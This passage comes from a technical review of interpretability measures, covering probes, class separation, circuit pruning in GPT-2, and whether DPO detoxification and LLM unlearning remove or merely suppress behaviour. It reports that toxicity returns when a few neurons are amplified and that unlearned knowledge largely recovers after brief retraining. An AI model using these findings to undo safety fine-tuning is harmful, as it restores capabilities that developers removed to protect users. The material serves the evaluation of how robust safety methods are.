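The trace ratio and NC1 can still disagree. The four points have a trace ratio of 0.25 but an NC1 of 0, because all the variation within a class is perpendicular to the class axis. Shrinking the class axis raises the trace ratio to 0.33 and leaves NC1 at 0. If the class averages vary in every direction, no invertible linear map changes NC1, so it can miss uneven shrinkage, as mean CCA can.

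The trace ratio has the opposite weakness. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it penalises a network for variance that doesn't affect the classifier's output, and instead uses tr(Σ_W M) / tr(Σ_B M), where the matrix M sets the weight of each direction. If M gives weight only to the class axis, the four points score 0. Among the paper's texture classifiers, lower ratios went with higher test accuracy, and limiting how far fine-tuning could move a network helped keep its classes compact.

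These ratios have no universal scale. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites values of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits and above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. Researchers should therefore compare a ratio with the unaltered network's ratio on the same data.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of class separation, which Papyan and colleagues discovered in 2020 in classifiers trained well past the point of fitting their data. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it for balanced classes by three conditions:

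- All activations in a class equal the class average.
- The centred class averages have equal norms and equal angles between them.
- The classifier's weights for each class point along that class's average.

With C classes, the cosine between any two centred averages is then −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. The definition holds "up to common scalings", so the averages still satisfy it after uniform shrinkage, but shrinking a single class average can violate it.

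Classes can still vary internally when NC1 is low. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) tracked classifiers on four image datasets with NC1 and a topological measure of within-class variability. At the last hidden layer, NC1 fell by two to three orders of magnitude during training, while the topological measure rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports that the optimiser also affects whether collapse emerges. Two fine-tuned networks may therefore differ in NC1 only because they used different optimisers.

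### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how easily a simple classifier could separate the classes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) treats each class as the cloud of its activations. The method projects the clouds onto n random directions, labels each cloud +1 or −1 at random, and checks whether a flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups. Capacity is the number of classes divided by the smallest n at which this succeeds at least half the time. If ten classes need 20 directions before an intervention and 40 after it, capacity falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

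(One formula printed in the paper instead divides by the sum of the success probabilities over n. That would make capacity fall as the classes became easier to separate, so it appears to be a misprint.)

A second formula links capacity to the shape of the clouds:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is the spread of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is roughly the number of directions in which the class varies. With R = 1 and D = 10, capacity is 0.2. Either halving R or reducing D to 4 raises it to 0.5.

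Capacity depends only on the directions of the activations from the origin, so multiplying each input's activations by its own positive factor doesn't change it. A mean shift changes capacity because it can move two classes from opposite sides of the origin to the same side, where a boundary through the origin may no longer separate them. Centring the activations before measuring capacity removes this effect.

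| Measure | Uniform scaling | Mean shift | Shrinkage along one direction | A different factor for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ratio | same | same | usually different | usually different |
| NC1 | same | same | same if the class averages vary in every direction | usually different |
| Angles between centred class averages | same | same | usually different | usually different |
| Manifold capacity | same | different | usually different | same |

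Chou and colleagues tested capacity on small networks in which they controlled how much training changed the hidden features. They found that capacity distinguished the settings better than accuracy, weight change or the CKA between activations and labels did. When they varied the quality of the features before training, the CKA with the labels ranked the networks incorrectly.

Their experiments with image classifiers show that a change that helps one task can harm another. They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and fitted linear classifiers to the last layer's activations for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The more training changed the features, the better the networks did on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved at first but fell sharply at the highest settings. In VGG-11, the CIFAR-100 classes had spread out relative to their centres, and in ResNet-18 they varied in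 more directions. A study of fine-tuning should therefore measure class separation for the old task as well as the new one.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Measures of class separation that ignore scale can't show whether a fixed later computation still works. A frozen probe, trained before the intervention and applied unchanged afterwards, is a simple stand-in for that computation. A refitted probe, trained on the altered activations, shows whether a classifier can still recover the information.

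Like the detector for French texts described earlier, a frozen probe can fail just because shrinkage has moved every score below its boundary. A mean shift can have the same effect. In both cases, refitting the probe would move the boundary, and the probe would separate the inputs as well as before.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can help explain a drop in a probe's accuracy without refitting the probe. For a probe that detects harmful requests, AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Shrinking all activations by the same factor or shifting them all by the same vector preserves that order, so a linear probe's AUC stays the same. If accuracy falls but AUC doesn't, the scores have probably moved relative to the decision boundary.

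Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to reasoning models made by fine-tuning those base models on another model's outputs. He also measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Frozen probe on reasoning model | Refitted probe on reasoning model | Rotation |
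|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

The frozen probes worked about as well as before despite the rotation. If rotation of the safety direction were the only source of loss, and each class were normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, a frozen probe would keep a fraction of the available separation equal to the cosine of the angle, here 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Only movement along a linear probe's weights changes its output, so some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect it. Directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

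The thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign but alarming requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models, but AUC on the same prompts changed by at most 0.042. A shift or rescaling of the scores would produce both results.

When a frozen probe fails, refitting gives an upper limit on how much of the loss comes from lost information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied prompts that assign a task to each of several names and then ask for one of the assignments. As a language model went through reinforcement learning on code, a frozen probe's accuracy for the right answer fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. In another analysis of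 the same model, they detected no trend for refitted probes. They caution that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from loss of information.

Intermediate steps can divide the recoverable part further. A researcher can test the frozen probe after restoring the activations' mean and overall variance, test it again after rotating the activations to match the originals as closely as possible, and then refit it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) used part of this approach on probes whose accuracy had fallen almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotation recovered about half the loss. Full recovery required a map that also stretched or mixed directions, so the geometry had changed, though the information was intact. In other networks, freshly trained probes also lost accuracy, which the paper interprets as real loss of information.

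### Baselines for a refitted probe

Refitting a probe can also make lost information look intact. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested image classifiers that were meant to forget one of ten classes. A refitted probe recognised that class with 98.2% accuracy in the original network and 45.1% in a network trained from the start without it. Features the second network had learned for other classes distinguished many images of the missing class. A score of 45% after an intervention would therefore not be evidence that the original representation of the class survived.

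*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It trains a probe only on inputs that follow rules kept during fine-tuning, then tests it on inputs that follow deleted rules. The probe can't learn the deleted rules from its training inputs, so high accuracy means the network still represents their content in the same form as the kept rules. Low accuracy could mean the information is gone or its form has changed.

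Regularised probes need extra care because they can lose accuracy when activations shrink, even if all the information is still there. Most refitted probes add a penalty λ‖w‖² on their weights w. If the activations shrink to a tenth of their size, the weights must become ten times larger to give the same scores, which makes the penalty 100 times larger. The penalty therefore keeps the refitted weights smaller than they need to be to match the original scores.

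Standardising each unit by its mean and standard deviation solves this problem. Tsatsos also does it to keep units with large values from dominating. The mean and standard deviation should come from the altered activations if the probe is refitted on them, and from the original network if the probe is frozen or the measure is cosine similarity.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy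 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Stronger weight penalties and fewer training examples could also increase selectivity, but dropout, a popular way to regularise probes, didn't reliably do so.

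Control tasks can also change how two sets of activations compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from easier access to word identity. Word identity could also affect comparisons before and after pruning. If accuracy falls by 5 points on the real task and by 20 on the control, pruning may have left grammar intact and removed word identity, which the probe had been using as a shortcut.

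A probe can reach high accuracy on a control task without being too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts as probes and reached 74.48% accuracy on random word labels, although other tests in the paper had suggested that this method learned little by itself. Activations that encode word identity make random word labels easier to learn, so part of the score comes from the network.

The control also has to account for the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same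 position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed the second control, so they had learned something beyond position.

### Information the network doesn't use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) therefore compares a probe on the last hidden layer with the network's own output layer. If the probe succeeds where the output layer fails, the class information is present but the network uses it badly. The paper retrains only the output layer, on 20 images per class, to test whether that layer is at fault.

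Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which an offset alone causes the failure. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, and the network gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, always below the first, so the network always answers 0. But the second logit still determines Z, so a probe reading the logits would be right on every input the network gets wrong.

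### Pruning a known circuit

A causal test is strongest when researchers already know which components do the task. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) used the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and S-Inhibition heads keep them from copying the repeated name.

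The researchers made twelve pruned models, one for each combination of component (attention heads or feed-forward neurons), selection method (by weight magnitude or at random) and fraction removed (30%, 50% or 70%). They didn't adjust the remaining weights. On 300 sentences, the unpruned model chose the correct name 94.8% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher than the incorrect name's by an average of 2.942. The unpruned model's perplexity on short stories was 11.54.

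The table gives the Name Movers' direct contribution to the correct name's lead as a percentage of their original contribution. A negative value means they now reduce that lead. The CKA values compare each pruned model with the original.

| Removed | Accuracy | Lead in logits | Name Mover contribution | Perplexity | CKA, all layers | CKA, last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of neurons, magnitude | 17.7 | −2.475 | −30.8 | 74.61 | 0.698 | 0.508 |
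| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6 | −0.896 | −8.5 | 102.09 | 0.825 | 0.553 |
| 30% of heads, magnitude | 51.4 | 0.200 | 9.2 | 23.37 | 0.941 | 0.848 |
| 30% of heads, random | 36.4 | −0.706 | −8.9 | 140.10 | 0.801 | 0.648 |
| 50% of neurons, magnitude | 33.7 | −1.318 | −10.9 | 262.28 | 0.577 | 0.366 |
| 50% of neurons, random | 38.2 | −0.502 | −4.0 | 300.49 | 0.791 | 0.520 |
| 50% of heads, magnitude | 45.7 | −0.199 | 0 | 41.24 | 0.917 | 0.773 |
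| 50% of heads, random | 31.0 | −0.593 | −5.3 | 140.65 | 0.817 | 0.647 |
| 70% of neurons, magnitude | 42.2 | −0.692 | −4.4 | 18,934 | 0.500 | 0.267 |
| 70% of neurons, random | 47.9 | −0.038 | −1.2 | 1,126 | 0.646 | 0.260 |
| 70% of heads, magnitude | 47.9 | −0.113 | 0 | 83.79 | 0.851 | 0.608 |
| 70% of heads, random | 41.6 | −0.242 | −2.1 | 538.39 | 0.705 | 0.333 |

Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude left all 26 circuit heads in place but produced the lowest accuracy in the study. The Name Movers' contribution fell from +3.576 to −1.102 logits, and one of them gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. This model had a lower perplexity than the one that had lost 30% of its heads at random (74.6 against 140.1), even though the second model's preference for the wrong name was much weaker.

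CKA did better at 30% sparsity, where it was lowest for the reversed model. Across the whole table, however, it tracked changes in the circuit poorly. Removing half the heads by magnitude eliminated the Name Movers' contribution but left CKA at 0.917. The model that had lost 70% of its neurons at random had the lowest late-layer CKA, yet it had almost no preference between the names, rather than a strong preference for the wrong one. In the first four layers, CKA was at least 0.9 for every model.

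Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that accuracy can also conceal such failures. Here accuracy revealed the failure, because 17.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. A general language benchmark that rarely required this circuit could have missed it.

They repeated the study on a second circuit, which completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. That task depends mainly on feed-forward layers. Removing 30% of neurons by magnitude reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while removing 30% of heads by magnitude left it at 66.1%. The components that matter therefore depend on the task.

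### Zeroed, faded and reversed contributions

A head's contribution can fall to zero, fade or change sign, and shrinkage can't explain all three equally well.

A contribution of exactly zero means that pruning removed the head. Rescaling can't restore it, because nothing is left to amplify. This is a structural loss, but it may barely affect a similarity score for the whole layer, like the deletion of a low-variance axis in the four-point example.

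A drop in a head's contribution can have more than one cause. After random removal of 70% of neurons, all the heads were still there, but the S-Inhibition heads kept only 6.9% of their contribution and the Name Movers had almost none. Uniform shrinkage of the residual stream can't be the cause, because the final LayerNorm would cancel it and every head would keep its full contribution. The heads' outputs may have become small relative to the rest of the stream, or they may be as large as before but no longer distinguish the names. Scaling each head's output back to its original norm would separate these two explanations.

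A head's contribution can change sign only through reorganisation, such as attending to the wrong name, because multiplying the head's output by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to "context poisoning", in which the damaged feed-forward layers give the heads misleading input. They say that magnitude pruning removed the largest neurons, which encode names and positions, but the method they describe removes the neurons with the smallest input weights. One of these statements must be wrong, so the explanation is unsettled even if the measurements are right.

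The reversal has several other possible explanations. Magnitude pruning selected neurons across the whole model, while random pruning removed the same share from every layer, so magnitude pruning may have removed nearly all the neurons in some layers. Setting neurons to zero also removes their average output, which shifts the mean of the stream. Replacing each neuron's output with its average would show whether this shift caused the reversal. The model may also have reverted to its behavior from earlier in training. Dahiya and Blondin found that partly trained models are more likely to predict the repeated name before the suppressing heads develop.

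The study covers one small model and one random seed. Each randomly pruned variant is a single draw, and removing a different set of heads might have given a different result. The prompts are synthetic, and the researchers didn't test whether further training would repair the circuits.

### Why the tests have to be combined

A probe can miss the kind of damage pruning did to the reversed model. If accuracy counts choices between the two names, always picking the name the model rejects would be right 82.3% of the time, so much of the information about the correct name survives even in the output. A refitted probe would probably find that information and make pruning look as if it had done little harm, even though it reversed the computation that uses the information.

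The next table gives each test's expected result in five simple cases. The circuit column assumes that no normalisation layer cancels the change.

| What happened | Class separation | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Circuit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations shrank | same | order of scores kept, threshold may fail | succeeds | contributions weaker |
| Activations rotated, later weights did not | same | may fail | succeeds | contributions disrupted |
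| The class direction shrank relative to the others | usually worse | threshold may fail | succeeds unless noise hides the classes | contributions weaker |
| The class information disappeared | classes overlap | fails | fails | no useful contribution |
| Later heads copy the wrong answer | may be the same | may succeed | succeeds | contributions reversed |

No single test can tell all five cases apart. A frozen probe may fail in any of the first four, and a refitted probe may succeed in all but the fourth. A weak contribution in a circuit test could come from overall shrinkage or from a weakened class direction. If a frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the information was not completely lost, but identifying the change still requires scale-matching and rotation.

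Circuit tests also depend on having found the right circuit. Li and Subramani compared two automated methods for finding circuits of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

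Even a correct circuit describes only the network in which researchers found it. An altered network may use a different circuit for the task, in which case the old circuit would look damaged even though the network performs as well as before. Repeating the circuit search on the altered network would reveal the different circuit, provided the search gives consistent results when repeated on the original network with different examples.

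## Removed or only turned down by fine-tuning

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to remove a behaviour, such as writing insults, or a piece of knowledge, such as the contents of a private document. If the model then stops showing it, there are three possible explanations. The first is erasure, where the activations carry no more trace of it than those of a model that never learned it. The second is weakening, where the feature that represents it keeps its direction but becomes smaller relative to the rest of the activation. The third is disuse, where the feature keeps its full strength, but later layers either stop using it or add something that cancels it.

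| Account | Size of the feature | Direction | Probes | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | as in a model that never learned it | none that persists | frozen and refitted probes do no better than on such a model | no faster than in such a model |
| Weakening | smaller | same | frozen probe may miss its threshold, refitted probe succeeds unless noise hides the feature | faster |
| Disuse | same | same | both succeed up to the layer where use stops | faster |

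*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses a similar scale and places most gradient-based methods for removing knowledge at the lowest level, where only the outputs change.

### A network small enough to check

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network that squeezes 16 features into four hidden units and then reconstructs them. Because they defined the features themselves, they knew exactly what each one contributed to the hidden activations. They trained the network to stop reporting one feature, B, by adding a penalty on its output y to the usual error:

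loss for B = (y − t)² / 16 + y²

The best output is t/17, where t is B's true value, so minimizing the loss only requires shrinking the output. Dividing B's output by 17 left its AUC for detecting B unchanged at 0.853.

Actual training instead pushed most of B's outputs below the ReLU's cutoff, and AUC fell to 0.504. Restoring a single number, the output's original bias, raised AUC to 0.820. The hidden layer was held fixed during training, so this is a case of disuse.

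A larger output doesn't always mean recovery. In these networks, features A and B shared a hidden direction but had opposite signs. Replacing B's score with its absolute value also made the output larger, but the network then responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and AUC was 0.159. A test of recovery therefore needs inputs that lack the feature being tested.

When Samanta and colleagues also trained the hidden layer, the length of B's contribution fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. A linear probe's AUC dropped from 0.867 to 0.511, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Even without the penalty on B, training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's contribution to 0.0025, because B interfered with them in the shared hidden units. When B never occurred in the training inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2.

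Even then, a more flexible decision-tree probe detected B with an AUC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. About a fifth of the inputs contain none of the other features, and on those inputs even a tiny contribution from B is easy to detect. Recognising B on them alone would give an AUC of about 0.68. Adding noise a tenth the size of the original hidden activations reduced the probe's AUC to 0.502. Whether B counts as weakened or erased therefore depends on how much noise the rest of the network has to tolerate.

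The result also depends on the activation function. With GELU, which has no hard cutoff at zero, suppression reduced B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left AUC at 0.851. Samanta and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how language models behave.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

The debate about language models largely goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the preferred text in each pair more than the original model did. Each pair contained a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same sentence. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

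To find out how, they split each feed-forward layer's output into one vector per neuron:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream, kᵢ holds a neuron's input weights, and vᵢ is the vector the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation mᵢ. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and selected the 128 vectors v closest in direction to the probe. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer of the original model lowered toxicity to 0.305, which suggests that they promote toxic text.

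After DPO, the vectors were still present, with a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99, but their neurons activated less. The residual stream had shifted by a fairly consistent offset, away from the region where it activates those neurons.

This offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, although most of their vectors had moved in the opposite direction. The directions differ because GELU gives a small negative output for a negative input, and most neurons have negative inputs at any moment. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and its vector changes by −d, its output changes by +0.1d.

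DPO did not reduce toxicity by deleting the toxic vectors, since they survived fine-tuning. Their survival is not specific to toxicity, because every parameter in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The weights kept their strength, but the activations that use them became weaker. The consistent part of the offset is a mean shift, which CKA would not detect.

Lee and colleagues made a few of the toxic neurons more sensitive to their inputs, and toxicity returned to about its original level. The vectors therefore still worked. But amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic, so this doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by lowering their activation.

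### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (first circulated as *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*). They set only the toxic neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO. The scores below come from a different toxicity classifier, so they aren't comparable with Lee's.

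| Change to the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons added less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the others added more.

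Yang and colleagues took the neurons that added less and divided them into four groups, by whether their vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. The third column of the table follows from these definitions if the activation keeps its sign.

| Vector points | Activation before DPO | Size of activation | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
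|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | shrinks | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| towards toxicity | negative | grows | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| away from toxicity | positive | grows | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| away from toxicity | negative | shrinks | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

Between 40% and 49% of the helpful neurons reduced toxicity through activations that moved further from zero, so DPO did not reduce toxicity only by shrinking activations.

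Patching all four groups matched or beat DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. This is partly because Yang and colleagues left out all the neurons that had moved towards toxicity. The patch also gives each neuron one fixed value, which removes its variation from token to token. Setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show how much of the reduction comes from removing this variation.

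A further experiment changed 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on where the neuron's vector pointed. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO. A size-matched control would change the same neurons by 1% each, up or down at random.

These results correct Lee's account of which neurons matter, but they support its conclusion that the capacity for toxic text survives fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues describe this capacity as thinly masked.

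### Reversing unlearning

Unlearning is fine-tuning that tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, called the forget set. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a short period of further training reverses unlearning. The paper calls unlearning reversible if performance on the forget set returns, and catastrophic if the model also loses abilities it was supposed to keep.

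The table shows results for the language model Yi-6B after 100 successive requests to unlearn paper abstracts and computer code. Unlearning used gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable. Before unlearning, accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on data the model should have retained. Each arrow runs from the value after unlearning to the value after retraining on the forget set.

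| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retained accuracy | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed ruined but recovered almost completely. At the highest rate, the loss was irreversible but hardly targeted, because the model had lost everything else too. Qwen3-14B, the largest model in the study, followed the same pattern. Its forget-set accuracy recovered from 48.4% to 77.0% after moderate unlearning, but only from 2.3% to 4.5% after aggressive unlearning.

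Xu and colleagues compared the models using four measures. PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal components of the activations before and after. PCA shift is how far the mean activation moves along the original model's first two components, and mean PCA distance is the average length of this shift over layers. The third measure is CKA, and the fourth is Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to each weight. In reversible cases, CKA and PCA similarity stayed high or recovered with retraining. In irreversible cases, they stayed low and Fisher information fell.

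PCA shift and Fisher information both respond to activation shrinkage. Shrinkage moves the mean towards the origin, which registers as a PCA shift. A weight's gradient is the activation entering it multiplied by an error signal, so halving the activation while the error signal stays the same cuts the Fisher value to a quarter. CKA and PCA similarity would stay at 1. Scaling each layer's activations to their original norm before measuring PCA shift would show how much of the shift came from shrinkage.

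For the same reason, PCA distances mean little when compared across models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost nearly all its forget-set accuracy at a distance of 1.79, while Qwen3-14B still scored 75.2% at 25.88. Even within Llama, a smaller distance didn't always go with better recovery. Gradient ascent produced the distance of 1.79, and retraining then raised accuracy from 0.1% to 73.2%. Negative preference optimisation produced a smaller distance, 1.26, but retraining raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%.

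Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like targeted, lasting removal. A method that updates only the most influential weights reduced forget-set accuracy to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Retained accuracy was 51.4%, so the damage elsewhere was moderate. But retraining on unrelated data is a weak test, and in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored most of the performance.

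Two other studies suggest that disuse is common. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tried to restore unlearned information with sparse autoencoders, and reported that most approximate unlearning methods leave it recoverable in intermediate layers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) traced the influence of individual neurons in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Unlearning mostly added influences that oppose the unwanted answer, and did much less to remove those that support it.

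### What relearning measures

Relearning speed measures how easily a model can acquire something from its current state, not what it has stored. In several of Xu's runs, retraining on the forget set raised accuracy on that set above the original 78.9%, to as much as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had sharpened the relevant features. A simpler possible explanation is that retraining exposed the model to the test texts again, which would help any model.

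The necessary control is a model that never had the knowledge, trained on the same data for the same number of steps:

extra recovery = gain of the unlearned model − gain of the control

According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless fine-tuning data should ideally not bring back the forgotten content in a control model trained without the forget set. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning only on retained data can introduce knowledge of the forget set into a model that never saw it. The control may also score well above zero before fine-tuning. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained without the forget set still correctly answered many questions from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors.

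Starting scores matter because unlearning can push a model below the control. If the control scores 40% and the unlearned model scores 0%, the first 40 points of recovery only bring it back to the control's level. In another of Xu's runs, unrelated data raised forget-set accuracy from 0% to 65.7%. Some of that was probably general language ability coming back, but it's impossible to tell how much without a control. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing methods at checkpoints with nearly equal forget-set accuracy.

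The retraining data also affects the result. *Erase or Hide?* retrains on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tests on the rest, so the model can't succeed just by memorising the test items. A substantial amount of the knowledge still returned. *BLUR* (2025) finds that recovery is stronger when the retraining data overlaps more with the unlearned data, so a method can look permanent under one test and fail another. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that its own method, JensUn++, withstood harmless fine-tuning in models as recent as Qwen3.5-9B, but this doesn't show whether it would withstand retraining on closely related data.

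Studies that include the control give mixed results. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), unlearned versions of Llama 2 regained TOFU answers faster than a model retrained without them, which suggests that traces of them survived unlearning. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, every unlearned model recovered more than the control on photographs of faces but less on handwritten digits.

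A model that had truly lost the knowledge should relearn it at the control's pace, so recovering less than the control is not evidence of erasure either. It suggests that unlearning added an obstacle or damaged the model's ability to learn. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports a similar overshoot before any relearning. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation made the forget set far less probable than it was under the reference model. Methods that aimed to restore the original output probabilities ended about twice as close to the reference.

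### Why fast relearning is not proof of survival

If an unlearned model relearns faster than the control, something useful has survived, but it is not necessarily the original representation. A minimal model shows why. Let s be the strength of a feature in the activations and g the weight that later layers apply to it, so that the output is gs. Training minimises ½(1 − gs)² by gradient descent on both s and g, in very small steps. The table gives the training time, in arbitrary units, until the output reaches half its target.

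| State after unlearning | s | g | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation intact, readout gone | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Representation at a tenth, readout intact | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Representation gone, readout intact | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Both almost gone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

Relearning is slow only when both the feature's representation and the later layers' ability to use it are almost gone, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If the later layers are still ready to use the feature, a model that has lost it completely relearns exactly as fast as one that has kept it at full strength. Fast relearning is therefore evidence against the complete removal of both parts, and so supports the view that fine-tuning only turned something down. But it can't distinguish between a feature that was weakened, one that is no longer used, and one whose representation alone was lost.

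Retraining only the layers after a chosen point helps distinguish these cases. In the minimal model, changing g alone restores the output if s is 1 but cannot if s is 0. Samanta and colleagues' networks behaved similarly. When the hidden layer had stayed fixed, restoring B's original output weights and bias recovered its output exactly. In a deeper version, where an intermediate layer had changed during suppression, the same step raised AUC only to 0.688, below its value of 0.787 before suppression.

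The later layers of a large model might instead learn to read the answer from related features, so this test also needs the never-trained control. Running frozen and refitted probes on both models before any retraining gives more direct evidence of what survived.
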